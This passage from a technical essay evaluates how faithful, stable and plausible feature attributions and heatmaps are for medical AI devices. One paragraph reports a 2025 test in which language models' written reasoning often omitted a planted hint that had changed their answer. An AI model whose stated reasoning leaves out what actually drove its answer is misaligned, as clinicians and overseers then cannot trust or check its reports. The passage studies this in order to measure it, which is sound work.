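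The sepsis patient with raised lactate and fast breathing shows how much depends on the choice of $I$.

| Finding removed | Actual fall in risk | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Breathing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If the tester removes one finding at a time, plain gradients have an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.01. If the tester removes both findings together, gradients score 0.04 and Shapley values score 0. Which method scores better therefore depends on how the tester removes the findings, even though the model, the patient and the attributions are the same.

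Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens more generally. The gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when the changes are tiny nudges to one feature, and Shapley values have the lowest when the changes remove groups of features with a particular set of weights. The choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best. That choice should follow from how doctors will use the display. For example, a doctor who wonders whether one doubtful lactate result is driving the alarm needs scores that predict what happens when lactate alone changes.

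### The model's reaction to odd inputs

All these tests can mislead because removing features creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. For example, a chest radiograph with a black square over one lung does not resemble any real patient's radiograph. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain background for a balloon.

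Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to measure how much a network's accuracy falls because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of unaltered images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

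The same problem affects medical images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. The researchers ran deletion tests on 116 scans and varied only how they removed patches. They painted patches black or white, filled them with the scan's darkest value, or blocked them from the network's attention so that it computed its answer without them. The table gives the deletion areas for random removal and three of the methods.

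| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM scores about the same in every column, but with black patches, random removal does almost as well because the patches themselves disrupt the network. If a manufacturer reported only Grad-CAM's score of 0.347, its heatmap would appear good, and a regulator would not know that random removal scored 0.355.

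The comparison also depends on which output the heatmap explains. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, such as "malignant", while some attention-based methods produce one map for all classes. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fair, its area with blocked attention rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the attention-based methods. They tested one network that was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may not hold for a better one. The effect of black patches is a good reason to repeat the check on any device.

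### Retraining and other repairs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with an average value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The tester then repeats the process with a larger share of pixels removed. Because each new network is trained on altered images, the altered test images resemble its training data. Removing the pixels that a good attribution method scores highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing pixels at random.

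ROAR was first tested on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried any information. The test used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as features were removed, which made the ranking look informative, but with retraining it held until the 12 useless features were gone. On three large photo datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random removal, but two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heatmap did much better.

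ROAR takes a lot of computation: Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each level of removal. A bigger drawback for a regulator is that ROAR tests the retrained networks rather than the device being sold. It can also mislead when several parts of an image carry the same information. In the radiographs that Zech and colleagues studied, most single regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. Removing a few of them would leave a retrained network's accuracy almost unchanged, even if the original network had relied on those regions.

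Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR can also improve a heatmap's score when the heatmap has gained no information about the model. They blurred heatmaps without consulting the model, and this improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently. The shape of the gaps probably explains this. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it cannot fill in a bird's missing head. A fair random control for a blotchy heatmap should therefore remove random blotches of similar size.

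In their theoretical example, images have two pixels, and only the left one predicts the label. A heatmap that always marks the left pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, even if the model uses the pixel on the right. ROAR measures how much the marked pixels reveal about the label, not how much the model used them.

Other repairs stay closer to the original model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes it, or trains it a little further, to make it less sensitive to altered inputs. Blocking attention to patches avoids inventing pixel values, but works only for transformers, and the network may still not be used to missing patches. Replacing part of a real image with the matching part of another, as DeGrave and colleagues did with left-right markers, keeps the image fairly realistic. This is easier with a marker than with a diffuse shadow in the lung.

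### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by changing the model while keeping the image the same. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. Once every layer is random, the network retains nothing it learned, so a heatmap that still looks the same cannot be explaining what it learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. If heatmaps of CT scans looked the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, they could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

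Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed, and its maps looked much like a simple edge detector's output. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, which makes features of the image visible in the map. A doctor could easily mistake the patient's anatomy in such a map for evidence of how the model reasoned.

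The result of a weight-randomisation test can depend on how the tester measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network for small medical images that produces its own heatmaps. After the researchers randomised its weights, the old and new heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 means the same pattern), which suggests that they had barely changed. But the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values have high cosine similarity even when their peaks have moved.

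*LAYER* (2025) describes a model of low back pain that scores layers of tissue. The paper treats a significant drop in the average size of the scores after randomisation as confirmation that they depend on the learned weights. The drop is weaker evidence, because halving every score would also lower the average but leave the display's ranking of the tissues unchanged.

Passing the weight randomisation test proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of random noise achieve close to the best possible score, because two such maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same. If the early layers ignore a plain background, no later layer can use it, so the background should stay blank in the map even when the tester randomises the later layers. In their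 experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients on a test that covered up parts of the image. Weight randomisation can expose a method that ignores the model altogether, but it cannot rank the methods that do use the model.

### Models whose reasoning is known

Lago and colleagues also describe a white-box check, in which the tester applies the attribution method to a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, and compares the scores with the model's actual rules. The sepsis formula could serve as the transparent model. It contains lactate and breathing but not the patient's ward, so an attribution meant to show what the formula uses should give the ward a score of zero. SHAP with conditional averages would fail this check because it assigns nonzero scores to features that are merely correlated with lactate.

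This check works for SHAP and LIME, which can explain any kind of model. Grad-CAM works only on neural networks, so the tester has to train one whose behavior is known, for example by adding a small mark to every training image that shows pneumonia and to no others. The tester must then confirm that the network uses the mark by adding it to healthy images and seeing whether the predicted risk rises sharply. If it does, the tester can check whether the heatmap highlights the mark. A method that fails this easy test is probably unreliable on harder cases. Success is less informative, because a manufacturer's network may combine hundreds of faint cues instead of relying on one obvious mark.

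### Do the measures agree?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular fidelity measures correlate only weakly, so the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. The paper recommends using several measures and publishing the disagreements.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. They compare infidelity with two measures for explanations that mark a set of features $R$ as important:

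$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_{R})$$

Here $x_R$ is the input with only the marked features left in. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the marked features, and low sufficiency is good because it means those features were enough by themselves to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

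Suppose a model gives a pneumonia risk of 0.90 if it finds a shadow in either lung. A patient has shadows in both, but the heatmap marks only the left one. Hiding only the right lung leaves the risk at 0.90, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Hiding only the left lung also leaves it at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0, the score of a useless explanation. Both scores are correct because the left shadow was enough for the prediction but not necessary.

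Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a developer should first decide what the explanation claims and then choose a measure that tests that claim. Their case study is about refused loans, but the advice applies well to medical devices. For example, "the model would have changed its answer without this region" and "this region alone justifies the answer" are different claims, and a manufacturer that only labels regions "areas of interest" makes neither.

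### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that all complete and linear attribution methods share a limit that better testing cannot remove. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

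The theorem concerns how the model behaves for inputs close to the patient's, for example whether slightly more lactate would raise or lower the predicted risk. It makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, which is nearly always true. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any specified way inside that range and to follow a simple bent line outside it, which is true of moderately sized neural networks.

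Suppose somebody uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably their rule recognises each behaviour, taking the worst case over all the models allowed. Then, for every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

Suppose three models predict risk from lactate alone, and each gives a risk of 0.30 at a baseline lactate of 1 and 0.60 for a patient whose lactate is 4. Completeness requires a lactate score of 0.30 for all three models, which is the difference between the two risks.

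| How risk changes with lactate | Score for lactate | Effect of slightly more lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 1 through 4 and beyond | 0.30 | Risk rises |
| Climbs to 0.60 at 2, then stays flat | 0.30 | None |
| Climbs to 0.70 at 3, then falls through 0.60 at 4 | 0.30 | Risk falls |

A positive score therefore does not mean raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean the model ignores the feature, since the output can return to its baseline value and still be changing steeply at that point. In the full proof, Bilodeau and colleagues do the same with many features, keeping the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changing it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they choose.

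The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, none of them clinical, and tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature raises the output and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

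Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. Based on a literature review, they gave exact SHAP values five out of five for including the features that influence the output and for leaving out only irrelevant ones. But exact Shapley values are compatible with all three lactate curves, so such a high score cannot justify using SHAP to predict the effect of a small change.

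Despite the theorem, the scores reveal how a linear model behaves. For any model, they correctly divide the difference from the baseline among the features, according to the method's own rules. The proof covers only features that can take more than a few values, so it does not apply to yes-or-no findings. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which is not complete, but this is not evidence that Grad-CAM's attributions reflect the model.

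Someone with a precise question can usually skip the attribution and query the model. To find out whether it responds to a feature, the tester varies that feature at random $n$ times and looks for a change in output. A model that ignores the feature never reacts, so there are no false alarms. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a real response is at least

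$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

where $\delta$ is how far the tester varies the feature and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest response that matters. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries detect a response 92% of the time. The number grows quickly when several features may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark on a radiograph, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a manufacturer's computers, although $L$ is hard to establish for a deep network and may be far larger than 1.

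DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was a direct query of this kind. What the heatmap contributed was the idea of testing the marker.

### Medical language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attribution methods can score each one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency suit this case well. If a model reads a patient's notes and gives a heart attack a probability of 0.90, the tester can delete "crushing chest pain" to measure comprehensiveness and, separately, delete everything else to measure sufficiency. Both results are worth reporting, because Shanklin and colleagues' proof means that either could mislead alone. Clinical notes add difficulties, because deleting "no" from "no fever" reverses the meaning, and a diagnosis that appears six times in a discharge letter will seem unimportant if the tester removes it only once.

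To test whether a chatbot's answer depends on a source it cites, the tester can remove the document and ask again, or edit the document to reverse its conclusion. For example, a chatbot might cite a trial when it recommends a blood thinner. If it still recommends the drug after either change, its answer did not depend on the cited text, though it may have learned about the trial during training. Chatbots' answers often vary at random, so the tester needs to run each version many times and compare how often the chatbot recommends the drug.

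A model's written reasoning is also generated text and may omit what changed the answer. To test this, a tester can add a cue to the notes, such as "the consultant suspects a clot in the lung". If the diagnosis changes, the reasoning should mention the consultant. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of test by adding hints to general exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old and the questions were not patient records, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own system and notes.

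## How stable are attributions, and how stable can they be?

Attributions tend to be stable when a few findings clearly dominate a prediction. They are much less stable when findings carry overlapping information, such as two blood tests that always rise and fall together. Retraining the same model on the same patients can then reverse which test appears more important. According to a 2026 theorem, any ranking must either contradict some of the retrained models or leave the two tests unranked.

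### Measuring a change in an explanation

| What changes | Medical example | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | A repeat radiograph at a lower radiation dose | Maximum sensitivity, image similarity |
| The trained model | The same training data with a new random seed | Rank correlation, how often two features swap places |
| The settings | A different baseline or reference group | Rank correlation, overlap of the top features |
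| The attribution method | LIME in place of SHAP | Overlap of the top features |

Yeh and colleagues, who proposed infidelity, also proposed maximum sensitivity. It is the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ that any input within a distance $r$ of the patient's own input can cause:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Suppose the sepsis patient's lactate is 1 on the model's scale, but measurement error could make it read as low as 0.9. At 0.9, the Shapley values are 0.27 for lactate and 0.19 for breathing, instead of 0.30 and 0.20. The maximum sensitivity is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.01^2}$, or about 0.03.

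The tester should set $r$ to match changes that happen in hospitals. A lower dose makes a radiograph grainier, a patient may stand slightly rotated or breathe in less deeply, and a repeat blood test rarely gives exactly the same number. If the patient has moved two centimetres to the left, the heatmap should move too, so the tester must line up the two images before comparing their heatmaps. The tester should also check the model's output, because a very low dose can hide a small tumour, and then the heatmap should change.

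One common measure for heatmaps is structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Another is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both heatmaps mark divided by the area that either marks. IoU needs a comparison with chance, because two random masks that each cover 80% of an image have an IoU of about 0.67.

For ranked findings, Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of $n$ features in two lists, where $d_i$ is the number of places feature $i$ has moved:

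$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the top two of five features swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.90, although the doctor now sees a different main reason. *Explainability in action*, a study of healthcare models, instead averages the correlations for the top two, three, four and five features, which gives the same swap a score of 0.30.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed simpler measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both lists. For the top three findings in this example, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is one third.

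### Why stability alone proves little

A program that drew the same lung outline on every chest radiograph would be perfectly stable but worthless, because its heatmaps would not depend on the network. Its maximum sensitivity would be zero, and retraining the network would never change the heatmaps.

A good explanation also has to change when the basis for the model's prediction changes. When the lactate reading falls from 1 to 0.9, the predicted risk falls from 0.60 to 0.56, so the Shapley values must fall by 0.04 in total, and a sensitivity of zero would be an error. In DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, a heatmap unchanged by the swap would not have shown why the predicted risk jumped. Testers therefore need some changes that should leave the explanation unchanged and others that should alter it.

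*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* argues that an explanation is clinically trustworthy only if it remains consistent across models. That requirement is reasonable for an explanation meant to reveal something about the disease, but not for one meant to describe a particular device, since two equally accurate models can rely on different findings.

### The impossibility theorem

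Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that these two demands conflict when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it agrees with the order of the model's own attribution scores.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This differs from the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns what the scores add up to.

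The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that training can produce two models that score the overlapping features in opposite orders. If the features are A and B, a complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A first for every model. But some model scores B higher, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. The same argument works if the ranking puts B first.

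Haemoglobin and haematocrit are close to interchangeable, because both measure how much of the blood consists of red cells or their contents. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model of surgical risk 20 times, and haemoglobin ranks above haematocrit in 11 of the models and below it in 9. Always listing haemoglobin first would be stable and complete but would contradict 9 models. Reporting each model's own order would be faithful and complete but unstable. Two models drawn at random with replacement would agree with probability

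$$\left(\tfrac{11}{20}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{9}{20}\right)^2=0.505$$

which is about as often as two coin tosses. The manufacturer could also report a tie, which is stable but incomplete. By the formal definition that Caraker and colleagues give, a tie is unfaithful too, because it omits a difference between the scores. Their advice to "pick two" of the three properties makes sense only if a ranking counts as faithful whenever it does not reverse the model's order.

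Published flip rates need careful reading because Caraker and colleagues define the term in two ways. One is the share of models with the less common order, which is 45% in this example. The other is the chance that two models disagree on the order, which is 49.5%.

### When do rankings flip?

The proof is simple. Its condition holds only if the overlapping features matter about equally to the prediction and something varies between training runs.

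Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a public data set of 569 breast tumours, each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Perimeter and area, two measurements of nuclear size, had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped only 2% of the time, because one mattered much more than the other. In a set of real loan records, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The paper's subtitle, that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity", is therefore broader than its evidence.

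The models in this experiment used gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If an early tree happens to use haemoglobin, little is left for haematocrit to explain. In theory, the first feature's score should be $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the second's, where $\rho$ is their correlation. That is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but in simulations the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Without random sampling of the training data, the software produced the same model every time. Training on different subsets of the patients made the rankings unstable again, so fixing the random seed will not help a manufacturer that later updates the model with new patients.

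Neural networks were less stable. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of tumour measurements changed order more than 10% of the time. The researchers also kept one network fixed and varied only the reference patients that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. This made 47 pairs unstable with 50 reference patients and 18 with 200, so most of the instability came from retraining rather than SHAP's sampling.

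In a wider survey of 77 public data sets, 52 had at least one unstable pair. Caraker and colleagues also report instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" data sets, but that figure is weak evidence about hospitals because the nine include one on software defects and one on how chemicals break down.

These results mostly concern average importance across many cases, whereas a doctor sees one patient's scores. A simulation of loan applications suggests that individual explanations have the same problem. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

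Some clinical rankings are much steadier. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* compared the top five features across five training runs on each of two diabetes data sets. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was on average 0.92 on one data set and 0.88 on the other, or less than one swapped pair per comparison. Glucose and body mass index were the top two features in every run. This is consistent with the theorem, because neither can easily substitute for the other. The runs also shared much of their training data, so a new hospital's patients would be a harder test.

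### What the remedies give up

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging. The manufacturer trains many models, computes SHAP scores for each, and reports the average, while the device continues to use a single model. Interchangeable features end up roughly tied. The number of models needed to keep flips to 5% is about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies from model to model. The paper's summary promises that 25 models will bring the flip rate below 1%, but that result comes from simulated data. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, averages of 25 models still flipped 29.8% of the time, and the formula calls for about 120 models. The paper reports no flips with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models to draw from. If they drew without replacement, every average used the same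 50 models and could not have flipped.

A larger drawback is that the average describes what models of this kind tend to use, which may not be what the device uses. If a laboratory discovers that its haemoglobin readings were wrong all morning, the doctor needs to know whether this device relied on haemoglobin. An average that gives both tests equal credit could mislead the doctor.

Grouping gives the two tests one joint score, such as "red-cell measures: 0.25". This score is usually more stable than the two separate scores, and it may be all a doctor needs, but it does not show which test the model used. Someone also has to decide how much features must overlap to be grouped. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with a correlation above 0.5, but this would also combine features whose separate ranks are perfectly stable.

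*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* takes a similar approach to heatmaps, adding up attributions by image region and comparing the regions' ranks across many images. Individual maps can change with the training seed, but most of these summary results remained highly stable. These summaries can help a developer audit a network, but they do not explain its output for one patient's scan.

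A manufacturer could instead leave a pair unranked when the scores' confidence intervals overlap. In one simulation, this approach ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. Dropping haematocrit from the model would also end the ambiguity, but it would change the predictions and might discard useful information. If a device's model is locked, it is usually better to show that model's own scores and tell doctors which findings are interchangeable.

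### Does Article 13 require disclosure?

Caraker and colleagues argue that a provider that does not warn of unstable rankings is in "potential non-compliance" with Article 13 of the AI Act. The article requires the instructions to warn of any known or foreseeable circumstance in which using the system could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and they argue that the theorem makes unstable rankings a known circumstance. They cite Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which mainly concerns accuracy, but the wording they quote about risks to health is from point (iii).

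Caraker and colleagues' reading is plausible for some devices. If doctors are likely to treat whichever finding is listed first, an arbitrary order could harm patients. But swapping haemoglobin and haematocrit would seldom change treatment, and Article 13 does not require providers to disclose every mathematical limit of an explanation. They also claim that a ranking from a single model fails Article 13(1) whenever features are correlated. That goes too far, because the hospital is interpreting the output of one model, whose ranking does not change until the manufacturer retrains it. They acknowledge that no regulator has reviewed their interpretation.

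### Changed settings and competing methods

An explanation can change even when the model and the patient stay the same. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline, as lactate did when every patient in the reference group had a raised level. Smaller choices, such as sorting numerical features into a few ranges, matter less. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), using three ranges of equal width typically shifted SHAP scores by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder findings in the middle of the list but not those at the top. With five or more ranges, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between repeated runs with the same settings. Anyone testing a setting in LIME should first measure this run-to-run variation.

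Switching attribution methods can have a much larger effect. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and financial companies, none of whom worked in healthcare, and 21 said they often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

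Some of the measured agreement was guaranteed, because the criminal records had only seven features and any two lists of the top five must share at least three. In 86% of responses in a follow-up study, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule to choose between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Clinical studies have found similar conflicts. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared the pixels that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a large American data set, and found consistently low overlap. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that high blood pressure ranked first of 12 features with SHAP, eighth with LIME and last with permutation importance, which measures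 how much worse a model performs when one feature's values are shuffled. The paper attributes SHAP's result to joint effects between high blood pressure and other findings. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), SHAP and LIME agreed more than any other pair of methods, but their mean agreement was only 0.31.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the sepsis patient, lactate scores 0.40 with plain gradients and 0.30 with Shapley values, and both scores are correct because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and treat missing features the same way before interpreting a disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models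 so that explanation methods agree more, but agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are correct, since they can share the same mistake.

### Does stability belong to the model or the method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that stability depends on both the model and the explanation method, so nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method. They trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which training adjusts all the layers instead of only the last one. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and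 after fine-tuning.

The heatmaps come from two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses a more complicated weighting for whole maps. The table shows the IoU of the highlighted areas and the correlation between the full heatmaps.

| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, IoU | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
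|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by IoU with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3's IoU for COVID-19 images fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99 after fine-tuning, so AUC did not reveal the differences in stability.

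The reversal between the top two networks is less robust than it appears. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounted for 53% of each average despite making up 4.2% of the test images. Without that weighting, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019. Pneumonia is the only class for which changing the method changes which of the two networks is more stable. The ranking also depends on the measure, since ResNet50V2 comes last by IoU but first by correlation with both methods.

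Fine-tuning is also meant to change a network. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often its positive calls are right, rose from 0.77 to about 0.96. Some of the changes in its heatmaps may therefore faithfully reflect better reasoning, but the experiment cannot separate these from instability in the attribution methods.

The main argument holds despite these objections, because the same two versions of a network had very different stability scores under different attribution methods. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test at least two mathematically different methods before making general claims about stability. They note that the FDA scientists' framework, which includes a mammography case, checks stability within one method at a time. They also want manufacturers to name the method in regulatory submissions. When a device displays only LayerCAM,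 the stability that matters to the doctor is LayerCAM's. If a software update replaces it with Grad-CAM++, the old stability results no longer apply, even if the network and its predictions are unchanged.

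## Do attributions point to the evidence a doctor would look for?

Attributions often miss the evidence a doctor would point to, and even those that find it may be wrong about what the model used. On chest radiographs, the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside the diseased area much less often than a radiologist's own mark does. Agreement with a doctor's evidence is called plausibility. It is convenient to measure because it requires no experiments on the model, but without them it cannot show which evidence the model relied on.

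### Measuring agreement with an expert

For images, the most common measure is intersection over union (IoU), this time between the heatmap and an expert's outline. Software first applies a cut-off to turn the heatmap into a marked region. Suppose a radiograph has 400 cells, a radiologist outlines pneumonia in 40 of them, and the heatmap marks 60, of which 20 lie inside the outline:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{20}{40+60-20}=0.25$$

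The heatmap has found half of the diseased area, but two thirds of what it marks is healthy.

The hit rate, the share of images in which the highest-scoring point lies inside the outline, is more lenient. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heatmap with an IoU of only 0.078 that counts as a hit. In another image, a radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682 with the reference, but the point that should represent the finding falls outside the reference and counts as a miss.

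A tester can also divide the attribution inside the outline by the total attribution. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* compares this share with the lesion's share of the image, which is the score an uninformative heatmap would get. In the pneumonia example, that score is 10%. The comparison matters most for large findings such as an enlarged heart, which fills so much of a radiograph that even a random point will often hit it.

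For patient records, Lago and colleagues suggest comparing the ranking of features with established medical knowledge, such as the importance of high blood pressure and cholesterol in heart disease. If cardiologists rank five risk factors as age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and the model's attributions swap the first two and the last two, Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.80. But this knowledge describes populations, and blood pressure should get a low attribution for a patient whose blood pressure is normal. A fair comparison therefore uses attributions averaged over many patients.

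### How far do the experts agree?

Saporta and colleagues asked two radiologists to draw the reference outlines and a separate group to annotate the same images. The second group's average IoU with the reference was highest for an enlarged heart, at only 0.720. Their hit rate was above 0.9 for four of the ten findings. Radiologists agree more about where a finding is than about where it ends, so an IoU of 0.7 may be the best we can expect from a heatmap.

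Other references are weaker, such as the 984 boxes around findings in the large NIH collection of chest radiographs. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports that a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding, which software had extracted from the original report. We can't tell from one radiologist's box how much a second radiologist would have disagreed.

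Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps with eye-tracking data from five radiologists in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as one radiologist's gaze matched another's. Gaze data can include the surroundings that help a radiologist interpret a lesion, but it also includes places where the radiologist looked and found nothing.

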